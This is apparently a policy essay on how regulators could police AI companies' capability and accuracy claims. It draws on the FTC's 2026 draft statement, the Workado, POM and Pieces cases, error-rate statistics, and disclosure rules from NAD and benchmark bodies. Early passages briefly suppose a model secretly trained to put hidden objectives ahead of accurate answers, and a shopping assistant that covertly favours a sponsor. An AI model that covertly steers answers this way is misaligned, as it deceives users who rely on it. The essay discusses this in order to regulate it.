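Critics of any rule on AI claims worry that officials would use it to control what models say. A recent proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows how that could happen. On 1 July 2026, the agency released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and invited comments until the end of the month. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads existing law and would create no new legal duties.

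PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the argument that an AI company may deceive its customers if it secretly trains its model to put some other objective ahead of giving the best possible answer. AI companies market their products as tools that aim for that answer, and consumers trust them to try, so the advertising would no longer match the product. The FTC's main example is a model trained to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary errors caused by technical limits don't count as deception.

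A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives prominently. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that would require hidden steering, and it names Colorado's AI law as a concern.

The idea behind this is reasonable. A shopping assistant that secretly favoured a sponsor's products would deceive most of its users, even if the company had never explicitly promised neutrality. Sayyed criticises the draft but agrees that it addresses a real concern and that AI companies are not exempt from the law on deception.

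The first problem is that the FTC infers a single promise, made by the whole industry, from different companies' slogans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two other organisations objected in a joint comment that the slogans don't promise the same thing (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

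The FTC also cites a statistic that users accept more than 90 percent of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but does not show what users think the developer trained the model to do.

Critics also doubt that a model has a neutral state from which a developer could depart. After its initial training on text, a model needs further training to become useful, and people have to choose which answers that training rewards. "Accurate" has a clear meaning for a question about a date, but not for advice about a marriage. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law group NCLC, adds that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy.

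The most serious objection is political. Sayyed notes that the draft's examples are one-sided, including "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits. An unexpected refusal also steers users away from what they wanted. EFF and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science, and they urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

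Some scholars think the constitutional objection is overstated. Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs lack a protected speaker and so receive less protection than human speech. If courts agree, the First Amendment will be a weaker barrier to this kind of regulation, and careful drafting will matter more.

The proposal shows that the worry is realistic, but not that a rule on capability claims would be to blame. The FTC based its theory on its general power to police deception, which it would have with or without an AI rule.

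### Drafting that leaves model outputs alone

Sayyed recommends limiting the FTC's theory to things that officials can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company named. EFF and its partners accept that benchmarks could serve as evidence for claims that developers choose to make. Building on both comments, a rule on capability claims could include these limits:

- It covers statements that a company makes about its system, and never treats the system's answers to users as claims by the company.
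- It covers only specific claims that a test could show to be wrong. Officials may not infer a general promise of accuracy or neutrality from a slogan.
- The remedy is to correct or withdraw the claim. Officials may not order changes to the model under this rule.
- Required disclosures come from a fixed list of facts, such as the model version and the number of attempts. No company has to describe its own values.
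- The same standard applies whatever political view a claim or model appears to favour.

Some cases would still be hard under these limits, because checking a claim sometimes means looking at outputs. Suppose a developer says its model makes up facts in 4 percent of answers on a named test. A regulator could check whether the developer ran that test, applied its stated grading rules and got 4 percent, without deciding for itself which answers were right.

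The rule should not cover a claim like "Our model is politically neutral" unless the developer ties it to a particular test, because a regulator would otherwise have to decide what neutrality means. Some developers would get away with dubious claims of neutrality, but that seems better than having officials grade political opinions.

None of this would bind the FTC when it uses its general powers. If Congress wanted to rule out the accuracy theory altogether, it would have to say so in the statute.

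### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law that takes effect in January 2027, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar revenue threshold would make sense for expensive duties. The $40,000 benchmark run that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues described would cost less than 0.01 percent of $500 million, but a fifth of a project's $200,000 annual budget.

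The same line would be a poor way to decide who must tell the truth. Cognition was a start-up when it released its misleading Devin video. The FTC's past cases over AI capability claims have involved companies such as DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Neither was a leading model developer. Customers can lose just as much by believing a small company's false claim, and journalists and rival laboratories are less likely to check it.

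A rule could have two tiers. Every seller would have to avoid misleading claims and disclose any important missing facts, which takes little work when the seller already knows them. Only the largest developers would have to file material with a regulator or register tests. A revenue threshold is easy to verify, but it can miss a well-funded company that has barely begun to sell. The rule might also count money raised from investors, since capability claims often help companies raise it.

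Open-weight projects let anyone download a model, often for free, but price alone shouldn't decide whether the rule applies. A hobbyist who posts a model and a rough score isn't selling anything, and a legal duty might discourage them from sharing it. A company may give a model away to attract investors or sell related services, and then its claims are promotion. The company should be responsible only for the version it released, because it can't control how others modify it afterwards.

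The same rule should apply to foreign developers when they promote a product to domestic customers. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by moving its headquarters abroad, and domestic firms would bear costs that their foreign competitors don't. AB 2013 works roughly this way, since it applies to developers that provide models in California, wherever they are based.

Enforcement is harder when a foreign company has no local office or assets. The defendants in *ONY* included Chiesi, an Italian company, and Cornerstone, which marketed Chiesi's product in the United States. An AI regulator could similarly pursue a domestic cloud company that repeats a foreign developer's claims in its own advertising. The regulator should not hold the cloud company responsible merely for hosting the model, because that would give hosts a reason to drop small and foreign projects whose claims they can't check.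 The regulator would still be unable to act against some foreign claims, and customers would have to judge those themselves.

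## How much evidence a claim should need

American advertising law requires companies, including AI developers, to have evidence (called substantiation) for a factual claim before publishing it. The law doesn't set a fixed number of tests. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing.

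### A reasonable basis, held in advance

In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that consumers who read an objective claim about a product assume the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company without one therefore deceives them, even if the claim later proves true. The agency may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be, but that evidence doesn't excuse the company. For example, a developer breaks this rule if it advertises that its model resolves 90 percent of customer calls before running a proper test, even if a later test confirms the figure.

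If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

A modest test would probably be enough to support a claim about an AI tool that suggests recipes, since a false claim might lead to nothing worse than a bad dinner, but a claim about a tool that suggests drug doses would need far more evidence.

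### Health claims and POM Wonderful

The FTC is stricter about claims that a product treats or prevents disease. Between 2003 and 2010, the juice company POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate products helped with heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had spent more than $35 million on research, and Judge Srinivasan's opinion in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes how it used the results.

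One study followed ten patients who drank POM's pomegranate juice and nine who didn't. After a year, the walls of the drinkers' neck arteries were up to 30 percent thinner than at the start, while the other patients' artery walls had thickened by 9 percent. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure for years after the larger studies had finished, and didn't mention them. In a study of erectile dysfunction, POM promoted the answers to a single unvalidated question, which came close to statistical significance, even though a validated 15-question measure showed no benefit.

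The appeals court agreed with the FTC that these advertisements were deceptive. It distinguished an efficacy claim (the product works) from an establishment claim (science has shown that it works). A company that says its product is "medically proven" needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field. POM's disease claims of either kind required at least one randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to get the product or a substitute. The advertisements were deceptive despite words such as "promising" and "preliminary", because the rest of the text was so positive.

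The FTC had also ordered POM to have two such trials before making any future disease claim. The court upheld a requirement of one trial but rejected the blanket requirement of two. It reasoned that a single large, well-run trial might convince every expert, and that banning the claim anyway would keep useful and truthful information from consumers.

A benchmark table in a launch post resembles an establishment claim, since it offers test results as proof. By analogy with POM, a developer that knows of two larger tests with worse results shouldn't advertise only the small, favorable one.

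### The standard for approving drugs

The FDA requires adequate and well-controlled studies before it approves a drug. The FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* says these studies are meant to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as an illness improving by itself, the placebo effect or biased observation.

The FDA usually expected two of these studies, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease. In February 2026, two top FDA officials made one study plus confirmatory evidence the default, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The legal standard stayed the same, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. Former officials quoted in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) worried about how the agency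 had developed and announced the policy. The FDA then issued draft guidance, which King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals* also describes as a move away from two studies.

Drug law and advertising law have both moved from counting trials to judging their quality. Judging quality also suits AI, because a developer can easily run many poor tests.

### Workado's 98 percent

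Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised on its website that the tool was 98.3 percent accurate on writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. The 98.3 percent figure came from academic text, but Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model identified only 53.2 percent of the AI-written passages.

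These two percentages measure different things. Suppose both came from one test of 1,000 texts, half of them by AI.

| | Tool says AI | Tool says human |
|---|---|---|
| 500 texts by AI | 266 | 234 |
| 500 texts by people | 21 | 479 |

The tool classifies 745 of 1,000 texts correctly, an accuracy of 74.5 percent. It catches 266 of the 500 AI texts (53.2 percent) and wrongly flags 21 of the 500 human texts (about 4 percent). A teacher who wants to catch cheats would care most about the 234 AI texts it misses, and an honest student about the 21 false accusations. A single accuracy figure shows neither number, and it would change if the proportion of AI texts changed.

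The FTC blurred this distinction in its April 2025 press release announcing the case. It gave 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Coin tosses would get about half of a mixed set right, whereas the model got 74.5 percent. That is still far below 98.3 percent, so the case against Workado doesn't depend on the FTC's error.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, applies only to Workado and its products for detecting AI-made content, and lasts 20 years. Workado may make a claim about how well these products work only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. The evidence must come from qualified people who worked objectively and used methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

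Workado must also keep the test data, the test plan, any statistical analysis, and evidence that contradicts its claims. It must keep documents explaining how it kept training data out of the test and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. It also has to email subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports.

The privacy group EPIC (2025) and the policy group CAIDP asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing. The agency declined, saying the order already addressed the alleged conduct. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include it. Customers therefore still depend on the FTC to review the evidence.

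The records listed in the order are a good starting point for AI claims in general. One of them explains why the test data suit the expected uses, and writing it would have exposed Workado's problem before the company published anything.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is something the AI made up or got wrong.

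In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General alleged that this and other measures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, gave no rate of its own.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), the company said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and didn't mention safety. It added that its system for classifying errors by severity had been developed independently, and that the industry had no common system.

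The settlement carried no fine. Pieces agreed not to misrepresent its products' accuracy, and to explain clearly what any advertised measure means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documents on the types of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, known risks, and misuses that could cause errors or harm. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

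Neither side published the data, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the rate, but they can work out how much testing such a claim would need.

#### How many outputs to check

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, which is just too high for the claim to be true. Each summary then has a 0.99999 chance of having no severe errors. If errors are independent, the chance that *n* summaries in a row have none is 0.99999ⁿ.

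If an AI system makes a severe error in 1 of every 100,000 summaries, a company that checks 100,000 summaries has a 37 percent chance of finding none, so a clean result is weak evidence that the rate is lower. With 300,000 summaries, the chance falls to 5 percent. A company that checks 300,000 and finds no severe error can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100,000. The rule of three gives this sample size by dividing 3 by the claimed error rate. If the check finds one severe error, the company needs about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim.

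Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Clinicians also miss errors, and if they caught only 80 percent of the severe ones, they would have to check about 375,000 summaries. Software could do some of the checking, but somebody would then have to measure how often it missed a severe error.

The unit of an error rate also matters. If a summary contains 20 statements, an error rate of 1 per 100,000 statements means about one summary in 5,000 has an error. A company with a smaller budget could check 3,000 summaries, find no severe errors and claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 summaries, which is less impressive but still something a hospital could rely on.

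#### What 48 successes in 50 attempts can support

Many AI claims are about common successes rather than rare errors. A robot that succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts scores 96 percent, but its true success rate could be higher or lower. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

1. Pick a possible true rate, *p*. The typical chance error in a score from 50 attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50).
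2. See how far the observed 96 percent lies from *p*. If the gap is no more than 1.96 of those typical errors, keep *p*.
3. Repeat for other values of *p*. The lowest and highest that survive are the ends of the interval.

If the true rate were 85 percent, the typical error would be about 5 points. The observed score of 96 percent is 11 points away, or 2.2 typical errors, so 85 percent is ruled out. A true rate of 87 percent is not. Applying the same test to higher rates gives an interval of roughly 87 to 99 percent. This is called the Wilson method. The simpler formula in many textbooks would put the upper end above 100 percent.

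A result of 48 successes in 50 attempts doesn't support a claim of "at least 90 percent reliable", because the lower end of the confidence interval is below 90 percent. With 96 successes in 100, the lower end is just over 90 percent, which would support the claim. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the customer's own use. Fifty attempts with the same cup in the same kitchen provide closer to one attempt's worth of evidence about performance elsewhere.

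### A proposal for grading claims

The table below is a proposal that no law or regulator has adopted. It follows the FTC's six factors in requiring more evidence when a claim is broader or a mistake would do more harm.

| Claim | Sample | Test population | Comparison | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can do" | One real success, with the total number of attempts | The task shown, on a named version | None | A full record that outsiders can inspect |
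| "Usually does" | At least 50 attempts, with the whole 95% interval above the rate claimed, or above half if the claim gives none | A random selection of the tasks advertised, none of them used in training | None | The developer may run the test if outsiders can repeat it |
| "Better than a rival" | Enough shared tasks for the lead to exceed the margin of error | The same tasks for both systems | The rival's current version, with equal limits and equal care | An outsider runs the test or checks the settings |
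| "Matches a professional" | Enough tasks to rule out a shortfall bigger than a limit set in advance | Real jobs from that profession | Qualified people with the same materials | Outside graders who don't know who did the work |
| "Safe" | For a named harm, 3 divided by the highest acceptable rate, with no failures, plus determined attempts to cause the harm | Ordinary, unusual and hostile use | The risk without the system | An outside body with full access and freedom to publish |

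Google's lightbulb robot succeeded 36 percent of the time, which meets the standard for "can do" but not for "usually does". OpenAI's mathematics release also supports "can do", because the company said roughly how many problems it had tried. Google's 96 percent figure at Mercedes-Benz can't be graded until the company gives the number of trials.

When a model is compared with a rival, only the tasks that exactly one of them solved help show which is better. Suppose two models try the same 200 tasks. The first solves 30 that the second fails, and the second solves 15 that the first fails. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the lead is probably real. A split of 25 to 20 would give a buyer almost no evidence of which model is better. A developer that tried many variants first would need a bigger lead, as Yang and Chen's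 corrections show.

The claim that an AI system matches professionals is hard to support with a small test, which often fails to find a difference that exists. If a system succeeds at 40 of 50 jobs and professionals succeed at 42 of another 50, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the system could be up to 19 percentage points worse. With about 500 jobs each, the margin of error would shrink to 5 points either way. Few developers have tested on that scale. Those who haven't could make a narrower claim, such as that their system scored 80 percent on 50 named jobs.

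Three thousand ordinary conversations without a dangerous answer support a rate below 1 in 1,000 for similar conversations. They don't cover attackers, who will look for the unusual prompt that works. A claim that a model is safe therefore also needs serious attempts to elicit dangerous answers, and it should name the harm, because no test can support a claim as broad as "safe" on its own.

The proposal asks for less than EPIC and CAIDP wanted from Workado, because it lets developers run their own tests for the two lowest grades. Independent testing of every small claim would be expensive and would probably favour the largest companies. For safety claims, the proposal goes further and asks that the outside body be free to publish what it finds.

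### When a claim needs a randomised trial

The court in the POM case required a randomised trial because POM claimed that its juice caused an improvement in health. Claims about AI can also be either causal or descriptive. A well-run benchmark can support the claim that a system "solves 80 percent of these programming problems", which describes what the system did. "Makes programmers twice as fast" is a causal claim, and comparing users with non-users could mislead because programmers who choose to use AI may already be faster, or may save it for the easy jobs.

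In early 2025 the evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the result can't be used to judge current models. It is still a good reason not to accept a survey of satisfied users as evidence that a tool saves time.

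Medicine has the most developed guidance for such trials. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2020, researchers should state which version of the AI they tested, how people used its output and what errors it made. Developers could report the same details for trials in offices or schools. For most claims about work, one good trial seems enough if benchmark results and customer records support it. That standard would resemble the FDA's new default. Claims about medical treatment should meet the stricter health standard that already applies to them.

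### Objections

Developers change their models after testing them, sometimes within days, so the results of a year-long trial may apply to a product nobody can still buy. The Workado order addresses part of this problem by requiring the company to have recent enough evidence each time it repeats a claim. A developer could attach a version and date to each claim and rerun part of the test after every significant change. If a model that passed 96 of 100 tasks now passes 85, the developer must withdraw the old claim. A fall to 93 could easily be chance, so the rerun would miss small declines. Claims about very rare errors are the most expensive to maintain, because every major update could require another 300,000 checks. A company that can't afford them should advertise a less ambitious error rate.

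General-purpose systems have no fixed list of uses, so no developer can test them all. A developer needs evidence only for what it claims. If it advertises its model for contracts and tax returns, it needs evidence on those tasks. If it claims expert ability "across professional work", it should test the model on tasks from a wide range of professions and report the weakest results along with the average. Some developers would respond by making vaguer claims, which the rule can't prevent, but buyers can treat vagueness as a sign that the evidence is missing.

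The most serious drawback of strict standards is that they may keep useful early evidence from being published. A small laboratory might have a robot that succeeded in three of its first ten attempts at a task no robot had managed before. Under the proposal, the laboratory could immediately publish that the robot "can do" the task, report three successes in ten attempts, and wait for more evidence before saying "usually". The exact count also qualifies the claim better than the word "promising", which the FTC found made POM's results sound better.

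Under a strict evidence standard, a company whose system really does match professionals might still have to wait months to say so, and some customers would miss out in the meantime. That delay is justified for a hospital tool, but a regulator should accept much weaker evidence for a tool that drafts party invitations, as the FTC's factors already allow.

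## What a developer should disclose, and where

Most capability claims are true only under certain conditions. A robot may need a tidy kitchen, or a model may need four tries. A developer with good evidence for its claim still has to tell people about these conditions, and even a truthful note can fail to inform them if it is in the wrong place.

### Why a true disclaimer can fail

People judge an advertisement by its whole message, and a footnote is a small part of that. A note can narrow a headline and leave it true, as when "US federal tax only" appears beside "Answers tax questions". But if the headline is "Does your taxes by itself" and the footnote explains that an accountant checks every return, the footnote contradicts the headline, and many readers will see only the headline.

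The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American self-regulatory body that looked into Google's Gemini video, also ruled on disclosure in a case involving the software company Oracle. Oracle had advertised its Exadata computers as "20x Faster" than IBM's Power systems, based on a comparison of one customer's IBM machine with one Exadata machine. BBB National Programs' *NAD Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims* explains that the disclosure on Oracle's website was not enough to limit the claim. NAD added that even a conspicuous disclosure in the advertisement itself would not have been enough, because an advertiser can't use a disclosure to correct a false claim.

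A disclaimer can also get lost when somebody posts a screenshot or a ten-second clip without it. It can cover the wrong things too. Google's notes on the Gemini video covered length and speed but not the typed prompts.

### Apple Intelligence

When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it put "Available Now" at the top of its web page about Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The page described several features that customers could not yet use, including the image generator Image Playground and a link between ChatGPT and Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Apple released these in stages between October 2024 and March 2025.

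Apple had written in a footnote that "some features will become available in software updates in the coming months", and it argued that this clarified the headline. NAD disagreed, according to Mon, because a limit on availability belongs in the main claim. The footnote also did not identify which features were missing.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (April 2025) reports NAD's findings that Apple lacked support for the claims when it first made them, and that the footnotes were neither clear enough nor close enough to the claims. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released but agreed to follow the recommendations.

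The "Available Now" heading also covered a more personal Siri, which was supposed to understand what was on the screen, use the owner's personal context and act across apps. During the inquiry, Apple told NAD that these features were delayed. Apple permanently withdrew a video demonstrating them and changed its other material, so NAD did not rule on this part of the case.

NAD accepted Apple's new wording. Apple put a prominent note directly under each delayed Siri feature saying it would be "available with a future software update". Apple first updated the page in mid-March 2025 and removed "available now" on 31 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025). The new note is no longer than the old footnote and gives no date, but it works better because anyone reading about a delayed feature will see it.

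The delayed Siri features also led to eight class actions, which became one case. A federal judge has so far given only preliminary approval to the $250 million settlement proposed in May 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 17 July, sets a basic payment of $25 per phone and a cap of $95. The judge did not rule on the merits, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing. The final hearing is due on 24 February 2027, and in November the lawyers expected to pay at least $61 per phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

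NAD criticised the footnotes but can't impose fines, and the $250 million settlement concerns features that NAD never ruled on. Citing the settlement as a penalty for a bad footnote would therefore be wrong.

Investigators at South Korea's Fair Trade Commission have recommended a fine against Apple over nine Apple Intelligence features, which could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million). Lee (2026), in *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*, reports that Apple advertised Siri's personal-context feature in Korean for early April 2025 and delivered it in October 2026. The investigators object that Apple did not adequately disclose how uncertain its schedule was. The commission has not ruled, and Apple has six weeks to respond. If the commission agrees with its investigators, a developer that doubts its timetable would also have to disclose that doubt when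 it advertises a release date.

### The refrigerator that knew 37 foods

Apple's problem was mostly about dates, but companies also leave out limits on what a product does. Jacobs, in *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*, quotes Samsung's claim that a camera in its refrigerator "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge, so you always know what's inside". Mon reports that the system recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers.

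Jacobs gives the number as 33. Samsung announced a count of 33 fresh foods for its 2024 model and later 37, plus 50 kinds of pre-registered processed food, so 33 and 37 probably describe different versions.

These limits are material because they matter to someone relying on the claim. A shopper who trusted the word "always" might buy butter despite having a wrapped packet at home. Samsung could have written "Recognises 37 fresh foods, unpackaged or in clear containers, in the main compartment", which is less exciting but still describes a useful product. Samsung agreed to change its claims during the inquiry, so NAD did not review them on their merits (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025)). Samsung has since announced a version built with Google's Gemini to recognise more foods, which is a good reason to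 name the version when stating any such limit.

A developer needn't disclose every limit. When Microsoft advertised that its Copilot assistant worked "seamlessly across all your data", the National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that it disclose the material limitations of Copilot's Business Chat feature, which needed extra manual steps for some results. Mon notes that NAD did not ask Microsoft to disclose limits that NAD considered immaterial.

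### Testing whether a disclosure works

In its decisions, NAD judges what a reasonable person would conclude. A developer can measure what people actually conclude by running a small experiment before it publishes a video.

Suppose a developer randomly divides 600 people into three groups of 200 and shows them all the same robot film. The first group sees no label, the second sees one in the closing seconds, and the third sees it throughout. Each viewer then says whether a person was steering the robot and estimates how often it would succeed in ten attempts. If about half the viewers in each group are wrong about the steering, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The experiment would therefore detect a large improvement but could miss a small one.

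A label may clearly help and still leave too many viewers misled. If it cuts the share of misled viewers from 60 to 40 percent, the developer should then try changing the film or its title, since a larger label may not fix the problem.

### How computing's benchmark bodies control quotations

Computer makers advertised benchmark scores long before today's AI models existed, and three industry bodies have rules for quoting scores from their benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly measure speed, which is easier to define than an ability such as programming, but many of the rules would also suit AI scores.

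The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs tests of processors and other computer systems. Anyone who quotes a result publicly must name a public source, state the date they retrieved the data, and include any figures that SPEC requires for that test. They may not compare results from different benchmarks. An estimate, such as a result from hardware not yet in production, must be marked beside the number, as in "198(est)", and visibly labeled as an estimate inside any graph.

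SPEC gives researchers more freedom, as long as they don't let readers mistake a non-compliant number for a compliant one. It requires their tables and diagrams to make sense by themselves, because people often copy them without the surrounding text. SPEC also defines "close proximity" as in the same or an adjacent paragraph for text, and visible at the same time for pictures. In both cases the intended audience must be able to read the type.

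The MLPerf tests measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that skipped the official review to put "unverified" next to each score. The main text, table or figure must identify the company, the benchmark version and the system tested. Anyone comparing two results must point out differences such as the number of chips. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra would have shown that Astra and the older Sol used different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3.

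The third body, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), tests database systems. According to an older guide, O'Reilly's *TPC Results in a Competitive Environment*, the council's rules require a company that quotes its system's speed on the TPC-C test to also give the cost per unit of speed and the date the system will be available. A similar rule for AI features would have prohibited Apple's "Available Now" claim.

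#### What happens on breach

In August 2009, Oracle ran advertisements in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist claiming that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a published IBM result on the TPC-C benchmark. Oracle promised to announce its own score on 14 October, but it had no official result when the advertisements appeared. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which oversees the benchmark, reprimanded and fined Oracle and ordered it to stop the campaign, according to the council's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009).

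Oracle's fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009), an official report dated 3 November, about ten weeks after the campaign began, prices an Oracle and Sun system at just over $18 million. The fine was less than 0.1% of the price of that one system. The public reprimand and the order to withdraw the advertisements probably hurt Oracle more than the fine did.

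MLCommons lets anyone report a breach. Once notified, the offender has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also demand a correction, issue a public statement, ban the offender from submitting results, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. SPEC's rules mention penalties but give no details. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* describes a case in which SPEC invalidated results because it objected to the way Intel's compiler, the software that translates programs for a processor, had boosted the scores.

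MLCommons can apply its rules even to companies that aren't members, because it owns the MLPERF trademark and sets conditions for using the name. The makers of an AI benchmark could do the same. But a university group that wants people to use its new test may hesitate to threaten a large developer, and a developer could switch to a benchmark with looser terms. The approach would work best for tests whose results customers already expect to see.

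### A proposed label for demonstrations

The label below is a proposal for a film of a fictional robot, Marlo 2, loading a dishwasher. No law requires such a label. It would stay on screen throughout the film so that any clip or screenshot would include it.

| Line | What the developer states | Marlo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How fast the film is playing | 4 times normal |
| Control | Autonomous, scripted, teleoperated or a mixture | Autonomous |
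| Takes | How many the developer made, and how many succeeded | 40 made, 18 succeeded |
| Edits | Any cuts, and what they removed | None |
| Version | The exact version, and whether customers can get it | Software 4.1, not yet on sale |

On screen, this would fit on one or two lines:

> 4× speed. Autonomous. 18 of 40 takes succeeded. No cuts. Marlo 2, software 4.1, not yet on sale.

This label lets a viewer of a two-and-a-half-minute film work out that the job took ten minutes and that the robot failed more often than it succeeded. Eighteen successes in 40 independent takes are consistent with a true success rate of about 31 to 60 percent.

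The number of takes is the easiest disclosure to manipulate. A developer could call its first 30 attempts rehearsals, or restart the count after adjusting the software. The count should include every attempt at the task from the first day of preparation for the film. If the developer fixed a real fault during that time, it could also report the results since the fix, such as "12 of 15 since the last change". Viewers would still have to trust the developer's count unless somebody could inspect its records.

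Some facts are important enough to go in the title as well as on the label. If a person steered the robot, the title "Marlo 2 loads your dishwasher" would mislead people even with "teleoperated" in the corner of the film, so the title should mention the operator. For an AI model or software agent, the control line should describe the input, such as "typed prompts and still images" for the Gemini video. If the robot practised in the same kitchen, the label should add "rehearsed here". Other details of the setting can go on a linked page.

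The label takes up less room than many subtitles, and developers who think it spoils the film can shoot at normal speed and have the narrator read out the rest of the label. A stronger objection is that the label could make a dishonest film more believable. Any factual statement carries that risk, but "40 made, 18 succeeded" is specific enough for a former employee or a court to contradict.

### A proposed statement beside a headline score

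A benchmark score needs different facts. In this second proposal, an invented developer announces that its invented model, Corvus 3, solves 82 percent of the tasks in an accounting test called LedgerBench. Directly below the headline, in type of a readable size, it adds:

> The model made one attempt at each of 500 tasks, at high reasoning effort and about $1.40 a task. We used our own scaffold, which customers can use. The result is the best of six variants tested, with a 95 percent interval of 78 to 85. We ran the test, and nobody outside has checked it.

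The 42-word statement covers attempts, compute, scaffold, variants, margin of error and who ran the test. A customer who plans to use a cheaper setting would know to expect a different score, and a journalist would know that the result is unverified.

Picking the best of six variants would inflate the score by up to about 2 points on average if the variants were equally good, and the interval does not account for this. The developer could avoid the problem by retesting the chosen variant on new questions and advertising that score. If customers can't get the chosen variant, the headline should make that clear.

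The developer could state the shared test conditions once, above the table, and mark exceptions beside the relevant scores, much as SPEC does with estimates. Repeating the conditions under every score would make a table of 20 benchmarks unreadable. Rivals' scores would need the same disclosure, because a customer can't interpret "82 against 75" without knowing how the developer tested the other model.

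The statement should link to a page with the prompts, the treatment of refusals and the full results. That page could also explain what the test measures and how the developer calculated the score, as Pieces Technologies agreed to do in Texas for its metrics. A short statement is not enough for tests of dangerous abilities, which need much more detail, along the lines of STREAM.

### Fair balance for abilities

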